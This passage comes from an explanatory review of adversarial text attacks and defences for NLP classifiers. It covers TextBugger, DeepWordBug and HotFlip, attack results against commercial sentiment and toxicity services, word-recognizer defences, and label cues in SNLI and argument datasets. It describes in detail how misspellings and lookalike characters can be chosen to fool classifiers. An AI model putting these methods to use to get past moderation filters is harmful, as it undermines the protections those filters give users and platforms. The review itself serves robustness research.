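*C*(*wⱼ*) = *F*(*w*₁, …, *wₘ*) − *F*(*w*₁, …, *wⱼ*₋₁, *wⱼ*₊₁, …, *wₘ*)

In the invented review, deleting "not" leaves "The jokes are funny". If that sentence scores 0.06 for "negative", the importance of "not" is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, compared with 0.75 when the unknown token replaced it. The two methods usually give similar rankings, but deletion doesn't require knowing how the model treats unknown words, so an attacker can use it on a service whose workings are secret. When the attacker has access to the model, TextBugger ranks words by their gradients instead of using queries.

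It then tries five kinds of edit on the most important word:

- **Insert** a space, as in "wea k", but only in words of fewer than six letters, since a longer word might split into two real ones.
- **Delete** a letter other than the first or last.
- **Swap** two neighbouring letters, again leaving the first and last in place, in words of more than four letters.
- **Substitute a character** with one that looks similar, such as "0" for "o", or with a neighbour on the keyboard.
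- **Substitute the word** with one of its five nearest neighbours in a table of pretrained word vectors, for example "silly" for "foolish".

TextBugger tests each candidate edit on the classifier and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. For "not", the candidates might be "no t", "nt", "n0t" and "never". A word-level model would read "no t" as "no" plus an unknown token and might still detect the negation, while "never" would preserve it entirely. Both "nt" and "n0t" become a single unknown token and reduce the score to 0.15, so TextBugger would choose one of those.

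After each change, TextBugger computes the similarity of the altered text to the original. If the similarity is 0.8 or below, the attack fails on that text. If the label has changed, the attack stops and returns the altered text. Otherwise, it moves on to the next word. Unlike DeepWordBug, TextBugger therefore makes no more edits than necessary once the order of words is fixed.

### Results on offline models and commercial services

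Li and colleagues first tested the white-box version on three models they had trained: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, a CNN and an LSTM. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time against logistic regression, 90.5% against the CNN and 86.7% against the LSTM, while changing between 4% and 7% of the words. The LSTM had classified 90.7% of reviews correctly before the attack, so its accuracy fell to about 12%. On MR, which consists of single sentences, success rates ranged from 80.2% to 92.7%. Changing a random 10% of the words succeeded less than 3% of the time on both datasets.

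The black-box version then attacked ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services. The last column below shows how many attacks on IMDB reviews still succeeded after Li and colleagues ran the altered texts through Microsoft's spelling checker, which takes context into account:

| Service | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Seconds per review | Success after spelling correction |
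|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 4.61 | 20.8% |
| Microsoft | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 23.01 | 32.2% |
| IBM | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99.28 | 27.1% |
| Google | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33.47 | 22.2% |

IMDB reviews average about 216 words, and TextBugger needed to alter two or three of them per review to fool Amazon's service. Li and colleagues report an average similarity of 97% between the original and altered reviews. So few changes almost guarantee a high figure, so it is weak evidence of whether the altered words were still legible. They also ran DeepWordBug on the same services, changing 10% of the words, and it succeeded on 34.5% to 68.1% of the reviews. DeepWordBug picks its edits at random, while TextBugger tests several and keeps the best.

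The attack succeeded less often against services that detect toxic comments, with success rates from 58.2% to 82.1%, including 60.1% against Perspective. Li and colleagues informed the companies, which replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions.

These successes are weaker evidence for the unknown-token explanation than the tests on the word-level LSTM. Nobody outside the companies knew how their services divided text into tokens. Adding spaces was the most common edit against Amazon and Microsoft, while substituting lookalike or neighbouring characters was the most common against IBM, which suggests that the services processed text differently. Some of TextBugger's edits also produce correctly spelled words. In one review, the attack on the CNN included changing "no" to "No". Li and colleagues suspect that the model had separate vectors for the two forms, so the capital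 letter may have switched the model to a different word's vector rather than producing an unknown token.

TextBugger's altered texts also transferred less well than DeepWordBug's. When Li and colleagues submitted film reviews that had fooled one of their own models to other models and services, between 14.5% and 39.5% fooled those too. One likely reason is that TextBugger stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just past one model's decision boundary and possibly still on the correct side of another's. DeepWordBug kept going until it had used all 30 units.

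### What readers noticed, and what a spelling checker repaired

To test whether altered texts kept their meaning, Li and colleagues recruited 297 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Participants labelled 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier, all drawn from film reviews and online comments. They gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. Most of the disagreements concerned a few texts that were ambiguous to begin with. This is much stronger evidence than DeepWordBug had that the original label was still right and the classifier was wrong.

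Participants also marked anything that looked like an error. They found 30.1% of the alterations and 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts. Spaces inside words were the easiest to spot, and replacement words the hardest. Online reviews contain so many errors that a few more attract little attention, which weakens Samanta and Mehta's objection that people easily notice such edits.

Spelling correction stopped most of the attacks on these four services, but between a fifth and a third still succeeded (last column of the table). Replacement words were the main difficulty, because the checker undid fewer than 10% of them. The test probably overstates how well the checker would work in use, because the attack had chosen its edits against classifiers without one. Li and colleagues note that an attacker could respond to a checker by replacing more words and misspelling fewer.

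The same caution applies to retraining. Both groups added altered texts to the training data, as Lowd and Meek had done with spam. Retraining raised one model's accuracy on DeepWordBug's texts from about 12% to 62%. For TextBugger, it cut the share of altered IMDB reviews that fooled the LSTM from 86.7% to 11.6%. Li and colleagues concede that a defender needs to know the attack and have enough examples of it, and attackers don't usually publish either.

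The ranking step has outlasted the models it was designed for. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, used it soon afterwards. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still describes a word's influence as the change in output from removing it. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) lists DeepWordBug and TextBugger among the standard character-level attacks.

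### The character model that failed too

DeepWordBug also lowered the accuracy of a character-level CNN, shown in the right-hand column of its results. Vocabulary size cannot explain this drop, because the model had no word vocabulary and therefore no unknown token to replace a word. The attack ranked single characters and replaced the most important ones with spaces, so that "could" became "co ld" and "reform" became "ref rm". The model still received all the other letters, but with Replace-1 its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 30.8% on AG News and from 95.2% to 46.4% on Amazon reviews with two labels. Accuracy fell much less on DBPedia and the Enron emails, where it stayed around 75%.

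Developers had often chosen character input so that spelling errors would do less harm. Gao and colleagues showed that it did not protect the model, but their explanation of why misspellings cause errors covers only models that read whole words. It does not explain why Pruthi and colleagues found that, for the same number of edits, a character-level model lost more accuracy than a word-level one.

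## Attacks on models that read characters and word pieces, 2018 to 2019

Models that read characters or word pieces rarely meet an unknown token, so there was reason to expect misspellings to harm them less. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, pointed out that a word-level model has no built-in information that "eventful" and "eventfull" are related. They designed a network that computes each word's vector from its letters, so one extra "l" should in principle change the vector only slightly.

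Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation systems that read characters or word pieces were very sensitive to typing errors. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. When they swapped two inner letters in every German word of four or more letters, a system that read BPE subwords fell from 34.2 to 3.4, and one that built word vectors from characters fell from 34.8 to 9.3. Real spelling mistakes, collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, replaced about 40% of the words and reduced the scores to 10.7 and 14.0. A native speaker easily translated a scrambled passage that the systems could not. But Belinkov and Bisk altered a large share of the words at random, so the experiment doesn't show how few edits an attacker would need.

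### Estimating the effect of one changed character

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) is a white-box attack that uses gradients to find a few damaging edits. Its main target was a news classifier that combined Kim and colleagues' character network with an LSTM.

The attack represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing character *a* with character *b*, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, changes entry *a* from 1 to 0 and entry *b* from 0 to 1.

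Let *J* be the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The gradient contains the slope of *J* for every entry. If the loss changed in a straight line, each entry would contribute its slope multiplied by its change:

*J*(after) − *J*(before) ≈ (+1) × ∂*J*/∂*x_b* + (−1) × ∂*J*/∂*x_a* = ∂*J*/∂*x_b* − ∂*J*/∂*x_a*

The estimated effect of a flip on the loss is therefore the gradient for the new character minus the gradient for the old one. In one of the paper's examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a news item from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gradients for the last letter were 0.1 for "d", 0.3 for "n" and 1.4 for "P". Then "moon" would raise the loss by an estimated 0.2 and "mooP" by 1.3, so the attack would choose "mooP".

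One backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient, gives the slopes for all characters at all positions. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible flips. An attacker who can only query the classifier would have to submit 13,800 texts to find the best flip. HotFlip runs the classifier once forward and once backward, then compares the differences in slope for all the flips.

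The estimate can be wrong because a flip is not a tiny change. Gradients had done poorly in Gao and colleagues' comparison for the same reason, but that comparison used only the size of the gradient, to decide where to edit. HotFlip also uses the gradient to choose the new character, and recomputes it after each change.

### Combining several changes

One flip is often not enough, and the best pair of flips may not include the best single flip. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step (ten in the main experiment), whereas a greedy search keeps only the best one. For each text, the algorithm computes a new gradient and considers the most promising next changes. It adds the estimated effect of each change to the total for the changes already made, then keeps the ten texts with the highest totals.

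A beam search that keeps ten texts at each stage and makes up to 20 changes needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Testing every possible flip of a 200-character text at every stage would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of flips, because they shift the letters that follow. Turning "past" into "pas!t" takes two flips, which replace "t" with "!" and the blank after the word with "t". Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five, because all five positions change. A longer series would tend to have a larger estimated effect just because it has more terms, so HotFlip divides the estimate by √(2*N*), the length of the vector that describes the edit, where *N* is the number of flips.

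### What the attack did to a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the AG News test set, or 760 items. They allowed at most 10% of the characters to change. They also required every edited word to be absent from the vocabulary, to prevent edits such as "mood" to "moon" that might alter the meaning. A word-level model would therefore have read every edited word as the unknown token.

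HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters when the classifier only had to be 50% confident in the wrong label. When the required confidence was at least 90%, beam search still succeeded on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially when high confidence was required, and an attack that queried the classifier with random character changes was much weaker. About 80% of HotFlip's edits were flips, and most of the rest were deletions.

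Ebrahimi and colleagues used crowd workers to check that the original labels still held after the attack. They showed the workers 600 items that the classifier had labelled correctly before any alteration. The attack had altered 300 of these, changing the classifier's label each time. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the edits added very few errors. The workers made many errors on both sets, perhaps because some news fits more than one topic.

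The method also works on whole words, but it was much less effective when the replacements had to preserve meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar vector and the same part of speech as the original word, and they left common function words unchanged. Under these rules, one or two replacements fooled a word-level classifier on only 41 SST sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Other researchers later used the same gradient estimate to find triggers.

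*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) applied HotFlip to the kind of system that Belinkov and Bisk had studied. It reported that edits chosen with gradients can do significantly more damage than those chosen without them.

### Why one letter can move a word so far

Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up which ordinary words had vectors closest to those of misspelled words, measured at the point where the character network passes its result to the LSTM:

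| Original | Misspelling | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| ships | hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

In each case, one edit moved the vector away from the original word and toward words with similar spellings but different meanings. Ebrahimi and colleagues selected cases in which the original was not among the five nearest words, so the table does not show how often this happens.

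The design of the character network helps to explain this. Its filters match particular sequences of letters, and in this experiment each filter was six characters wide. A filter that wide covers nearly all the letters in a short word such as "local", so changing one letter disturbs nearly every match. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) likewise explain in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that breaking up familiar letter sequences can produce a radically different vector.

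A character-level model computes a separate vector for each misspelling instead of using one vector for all unknown words. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that this crowds the vector space, making a small edit more likely to move a word's vector into the wrong neighbourhood. Separate vectors preserve information about misspelled words, but they also let an attacker choose from more vectors.

### Training on altered texts

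Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the training procedure repeatedly attacks the current classifier and adds the altered texts to its training data. To save time, they used only flips in training. They changed 20% of the characters in each text, choosing all the changes from a single gradient. The test attack also used only flips, but it chose them with the stronger beam search and had no minimum confidence.

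| Training | Error on unaltered news | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes added | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's flips added | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's altered texts gave the best protection and slightly reduced the error on ordinary news. But the classifier remained easy to fool. Its accuracy under attack rose from about 2% to 28%, if the success rates count only items that it originally labelled correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the difference between the quick attack used in training and the beam search used in the test.

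The choice of alterations used in training also matters. When Belinkov and Bisk trained a translation system on keyboard typos, its BLEU score on such typos rose from 6.4 to 33.3, but its score on natural mistakes stayed at about 14. Training on natural mistakes instead raised the score on those mistakes to 34.6, while the score on keyboard typos was 4.8.

Karpukhin and colleagues later achieved some protection against natural mistakes by training on random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps rather than on the mistakes themselves. This recovered about half of the lost BLEU points in German but only a fifth in Czech. Deletions helped most, followed by insertions, neither of which Belinkov and Bisk had included in their artificial errors. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which forces the network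 to rely less on exact positions.

### Four kinds of input under the same attack

HotFlip's estimate doesn't work for single-character edits in models such as BERT. Changing a letter can make the tokenizer split a word into a different number of pieces, so the original and altered texts no longer match position by position. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Encodings* that this rules out using gradients to search for misspellings.

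Pruthi and colleagues didn't need gradients, because they tried every permitted edit. For attacks with two edits, they kept the first edit that reduced the classifier's confidence most and then tried every edit to the remaining words. They used this attack on SST to compare four kinds of input:

| Input | Accuracy before attack | One edit | Two edits | Correct predictions lost to one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
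| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |

BERT was the most accurate model on ordinary reviews, but a single edit reduced its accuracy to 45.8%, well below that of the much simpler word-level model. The character-level model did even worse. The word-level model was the most robust, even though a misspelling usually turned a word into an unknown token.

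Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs an attacker can create. If the first and last letters of "beautiful" stay fixed, swapping neighbouring letters gives six misspellings, dropping a letter gives seven, and inserting one gives about 200. A word-level model turns nearly all of these into the same unknown token, so the attacker can do little more than choose which word to erase. A character-level model receives a different sequence for each misspelling, which gives the attacker a much better chance of finding one that changes the label.

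If this is right, insertions should be much more effective than swaps against models that read characters or word pieces, but only slightly more effective against models that read whole words. The results fit this prediction. With one edit, the word-level model's accuracy was 64.3% under swaps and 60.0% under insertions, compared with 53.6% and 33.8% for the character-level model and 64.1% and 46.2% for BERT.

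Comparing the three LSTM models with each other isolates the effect of the input better than comparing them with BERT, which also differs in architecture and pretraining. However, the character-level LSTM started with lower accuracy, and it may have had more predictions close to the boundary between labels.

### Recognizing words before classifying them

Pruthi and colleagues placed a second network, a word recognizer, in front of the classifier to limit the attacker's choices. It predicts the intended words from the misspelled sentence and passes them to the classifier. The same recognizer can serve several classifiers, and training it requires no labels, only ordinary text that a program has misspelled.

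The recognizer follows the design in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016). It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order, so "awful" and "awufl" have the same representation. A recurrent network uses the surrounding words to help identify each word. In the paper's test, this design recognized 99% of words with scrambled inner letters, compared with 17% for a character-level CNN. Deletions were again harder to correct, at 86%.

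Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer knew 10,000 words from film reviews. Any other word produced the answer "unknown", so they tested three ways to handle these cases:

- **Pass-through:** give the classifier the word exactly as written.
- **Neutral word:** replace it with "a", which occurs about equally often in positive and negative reviews.
- **Background model:** ask a second recognizer, trained on a larger collection of reviews with about 78,000 different words.

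The background model made the fewest recognition errors, so one might have expected it to give the best protection. When the experimenters misspelled every eligible word, it got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for the neutral word.

### Counting the attacker's options

Pruthi and colleagues defined a second measure, sensitivity, to capture how many different inputs an attacker can still produce after the recognizer has done its work. Let *s*′₁ to *s*′ₙ be the altered versions of a sentence, *W* the recognizer, and *V* the step that converts text into the classifier's input. Then

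sensitivity = average over sentences of [number of different results among *V*(*W*(*s*′₁)), …, *V*(*W*(*s*′ₙ))] / *n*

Suppose an attacker tries six misspellings of "awful" in a review. The recognizer identifies "awufl", "afwul" and "awfuul" correctly, but answers "unknown" for "awxful", "aqwful" and "awfkul". For these three, the background model guesses "artful" once and "lawful" twice. In this invented case, the sensitivity depends on both the recognizer and the classifier:

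| Handling of unrecognized words | Classifier reads whole words | Classifier reads characters |
|---|---|---|
| No recognizer at all | 1/6 = 0.17 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Pass-through | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Background model | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Neutral word | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

With pass-through, a character-level classifier receives "awful" and three different misspellings, while a word-level classifier receives only "awful" and the unknown token. The background model replaces the misspellings with real words, but its wrong corrections add new possible inputs, and "lawful" could make the review look more favourable. Replacing the misspellings with a neutral word leaves only "awful" and "a".

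The measured sensitivities follow the same order. For classifiers that read characters or word pieces, they were 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background model and 11.3% with the neutral word. For word-level classifiers, they were 11.3% with pass-through, 13.1% with the background model and 11.3% with the neutral word.

### How much accuracy the recognizer restored

All the defences in the table below made BERT far more robust, including After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector that Pruthi and colleagues tested for comparison:

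| Defence for BERT | Words wrongly recognized | Accuracy before attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background model | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral word protected BERT best, although it made about 50% more recognition errors than the background model. Its lead was small and almost disappeared with two edits. The results for the word-level classifier are clearer evidence that good recognition isn't enough to protect a classifier. With one edit, the background model raised that classifier's accuracy only from 58.6% to 59.6%, while the other two methods both raised it to 63.2%.

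Sensitivity doesn't explain every result either. For the classifier that read both words and characters, the background model had fewer recognition errors and lower sensitivity than pass-through. But after two edits, the classifier's accuracy was 49.8% with the background model and 56.5% with pass-through. Neither measure accounts for which wrong words the classifier receives, and an unfamiliar string may do less harm than a real word that suggests the wrong sentiment.

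Substituting the neutral word can also reduce accuracy on ordinary text. In one test, BERT had to decide whether the two sentences in each of 200 pairs meant the same. When there was no attack, this method reduced accuracy from 89% to 84% because it replaced some correctly spelled names. With two attack edits, accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 31% for unprotected BERT.

Adversarial training helped much less than it had against HotFlip. On film reviews, it raised BERT's accuracy under one edit from 45.8% to 47.0% and lowered it under two edits from 24.6% to 20.2%. The retrained models handled the altered training texts well but failed when the attack changed words that had not been altered in training. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a recognizer learns more from the same misspellings because its training data gives the correct word for each one, while a classifier's gives only a positive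 or negative label for the whole review.

### Stronger attacks on the recognizer

These accuracies apply to an attacker who makes one or two edits, never changes the first or last letter, and leaves short words alone. Jones and colleagues removed the two-edit limit and allowed one edit in every word. Even a limited search for such edits reduced the average accuracy of BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer from 78.2% to 35.3% over six tasks. Without the recognizer, BERT's accuracy under attack was only 6.6%, so the recognizer still helped, but much less than the original test suggested.

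Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested the remaining restrictions with an attack that could make up to ten edits per film review. When the attack followed Pruthi and colleagues' rules and edited no word twice, it succeeded on 70.3% of the reviews that the protected BERT had classified correctly. When it could also change first letters, it succeeded on 98.6%. With no restrictions except the ten-edit limit, it succeeded on all of them, using 1.3 edits on average.

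First letters matter so much to the recognizer because it stores them separately and was trained on text with errors only inside words. They also matter to readers. Sakaguchi and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes stopped 10.4 times per sentence in normal text, 11.4 times when inner letters were jumbled and 13.0 times when the beginnings of words were jumbled. Changing first letters therefore makes a text harder to read, which gives an attacker some reason to avoid it, but one such change in a review may barely slow a reader.

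## Words that give away the label in training data, 2018 to 2021

Word recognizers and spelling correctors do not remove label cues. In 2018, two research groups found such cues throughout SNLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses, and traced many of them to the habits of the people who wrote it.

### How writing habits become label cues

SNLI's premises are captions of photographs from Flickr. Crowd workers read each caption and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). MultiNLI, a later dataset made the same way, takes its premises from several genres, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

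Workers who write many such sentences find shortcuts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes typical ones for each label. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a detail that the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out, often an adjective such as "tall" or a purpose clause. For contradictions, they negated something or said that people were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For example, one caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis says that "at least" three people are there. The neutral one says that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction says that she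 is "not" taking money for them.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses suggest a neutral hypothesis.

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. An example that contains one can still be labeled correctly, since a hypothesis that begins with "Nobody" may well contradict its premise. But if nearly all hypotheses with that word are contradictions, a classifier can learn to predict the label without comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

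### Classifying the hypothesis alone

To find out how much the hypotheses gave away, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that never saw the premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a collection of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same test with an LSTM. The table compares both with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always answering with the most common label:

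| Dataset | Majority baseline | fastText, hypothesis only | LSTM, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

On SNLI, ignoring half the input still gave about twice the accuracy of the baseline. Poliak and colleagues also listed the words that most strongly indicated each label. These are the three most frequent words on each list:

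| Label | Word (share of its occurrences with that label) |
|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument (90%), touching (83%), least (90%) |
| Neutral | tall (93%), competition (88%), because (83%) |
| Contradiction | sleeping (88%), driving (81%), Nobody (100%) |

The counts behind these percentages are small, from 10 occurrences of "least" to 108 of "sleeping". Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, confirmed the pattern for "Nobody" in SNLI's training set, where the word occurs in at least 500 hypotheses and 99.7% of them are contradictions. Most cues are rare, though, so the classifiers must have combined many of them. Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because many workers wrote them by deleting words from the caption.

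A model can score well without the premise for reasons other than careless writing. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six, for different reasons. One dataset includes questions about whether the participants in an event were sentient. The model scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that saw both sentences. General knowledge is enough to tell that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. In another dataset, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the model seems to have treated bad grammar as a sign that the hypothesis did not follow. The test can show that hypotheses carry information about the label, but researchers have to read the hypotheses to find out what kind. Researchers still use the test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural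 Language Inference* (2026), for example, trains a hypothesis-only model based on ELECTRA, a pretrained network.

### Measuring the strength of a cue

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word *w* and a label *y* occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(*w*, *y*) = log [*p*(*w*, *y*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*y*))]

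Dividing *p*(*w*, *y*) by *p*(*w*) gives the share of the word's occurrences that have the label. Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and 57 of the 60 hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions. The share is 57/60 = 0.95, compared with 1/3 for all hypotheses. The ratio of these shares is 2.85, so the PMI is ln 2.85 = 1.05. An uninformative word has a PMI of zero, and the maximum with three equally common labels is ln 3 = 1.10.

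PMI does not account for the amount of evidence. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has the maximum PMI of 1.10 and ranks above "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues reduced this problem by adding 100 to the counts before computing PMI. Adding 100 to every word–label count in the example lowers the PMI of "nobody" to 0.27 and that of the word seen once to 0.01. The choice of 100 is a judgement call, however, and a different number could change the ranking.

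Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the ranking with a significance test. If a word had no connection with the label, the share *p̂* of its occurrences with that label should be close to *p*₀, which is 1/3 for three balanced labels. The *z*-statistic measures the difference in units of the variation expected by chance over *n* occurrences:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

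For "nobody", this gives (0.95 − 0.333) / √(0.222 / 60), or about 10.1. The next table adds two other invented words:

| Word | Occurrences | With the label | PMI | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 60 | 57 (95%) | 1.05 | 10.1 |
| A word seen once | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| A common preposition | 20,000 | 8,000 (40%) | 0.18 | 20.0 |

The preposition has a low PMI because it occurs only slightly more often with one label. But across 20,000 occurrences, chance would almost never produce even that slight imbalance, so its *z* is twice that of "nobody".

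SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so testing each at the usual 1% level would flag about 280 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided the 1% by 28,000, which raises the required *z* to about 5. They still found many more cues than a ranking by PMI would suggest. The words with the highest *z* for neutral hypotheses were "for" and "to", as one would expect if workers often added a purpose. For entailment, the highest was "there".

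Gardner and colleagues then checked whether such weak cues affect a trained model. They gave one-word inputs to an SNLI-trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

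### Should a single word ever predict the label?

A test can show that a word predicts a label, but not whether it should. Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding no single word should predict the label. Their example is "amazing", which appears mostly in favourable film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can also be negated or used sarcastically, and judges the review by how its words fit together. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature, so that only combinations of features are informative.

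They also model how a dataset comes to violate this condition. Suppose that a worker thinks of reviews in which "amazing" is equally likely to be positive or negative, but discards a negative one with probability *r* and thinks of another. For every positive review with "amazing" that survives, 1 − *r* negative ones do, so the share of positive reviews is

*p*(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − *r*)

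With *r* = 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the difference from 50% easier to detect. *z* would be about 0.5 for a word that occurs 100 times and about 5.3 for one that occurs 10,000 times. In line with this, Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset.

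One objection is that "amazing" usually does express praise, so a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes on real reviews. Gardner and colleagues agree that using the word makes sense if the aim is to classify ordinary reviews accurately, but they want to exclude it when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. Gururangan and colleagues raise a related problem with removing examples that contain strong cues, which is that a model needs some of them to learn that a dog is an animal.

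A word such as "amazing" can be good evidence that an ordinary review is positive and still help an attacker, who can add it to a negative review, where the usual correlation no longer holds. In 2019, researchers began to search automatically for words that would work as triggers in almost any input.

### BERT and the word "not"

In one test of argument comprehension, the use of cues was mistaken for understanding. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, collected 1,970 arguments based on comments on a newspaper's website. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would link the reason to a claim. The task is to choose the warrant that supports the given claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use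 Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

In a survey of 173 people, participants answered an argument comprehension task correctly about 80% of the time on average, and those with extensive formal training in reasoning, logic or argumentation did so 91% of the time. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task 20 times. Its median accuracy was 71.2%, and its best run reached 77%, although it had only 1,210 training items and was not given the background knowledge that the arguments require.

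The way the warrants came about gave Niven and Kao reason to suspect cues. Crowd workers had first written a warrant for the opposite claim and then changed it as little as possible to support the original one. Often the easiest change is to add or remove "not". Niven and Kao defined three measures for a cue such as this:

- **Applicability:** the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not the other.
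- **Productivity:** the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct.
- **Coverage:** applicability divided by the total number of items.

Applicability leaves out items where a cue occurs in both warrants or in neither, because the cue can't help a model choose between them. With two options, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50%. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61% over the whole dataset. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing on the remaining items would therefore give an accuracy of 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50, or about 57%.

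This rule cannot explain BERT's 77%, because the productivity of "not" on the test items was only 52%, so the rule would do barely better than guessing. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not". They also found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when to use other cues.

To measure the combined effect of the cues, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the argument that each warrant is supposed to fit. Its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They add these gains to 71% and conclude that cues account for the entire 77%. This sum is not convincing, because the gains come from the best runs of separate experiments and may overlap. The median score fell from 67.5% with warrants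 alone to 57.4% when BERT also had the reason.

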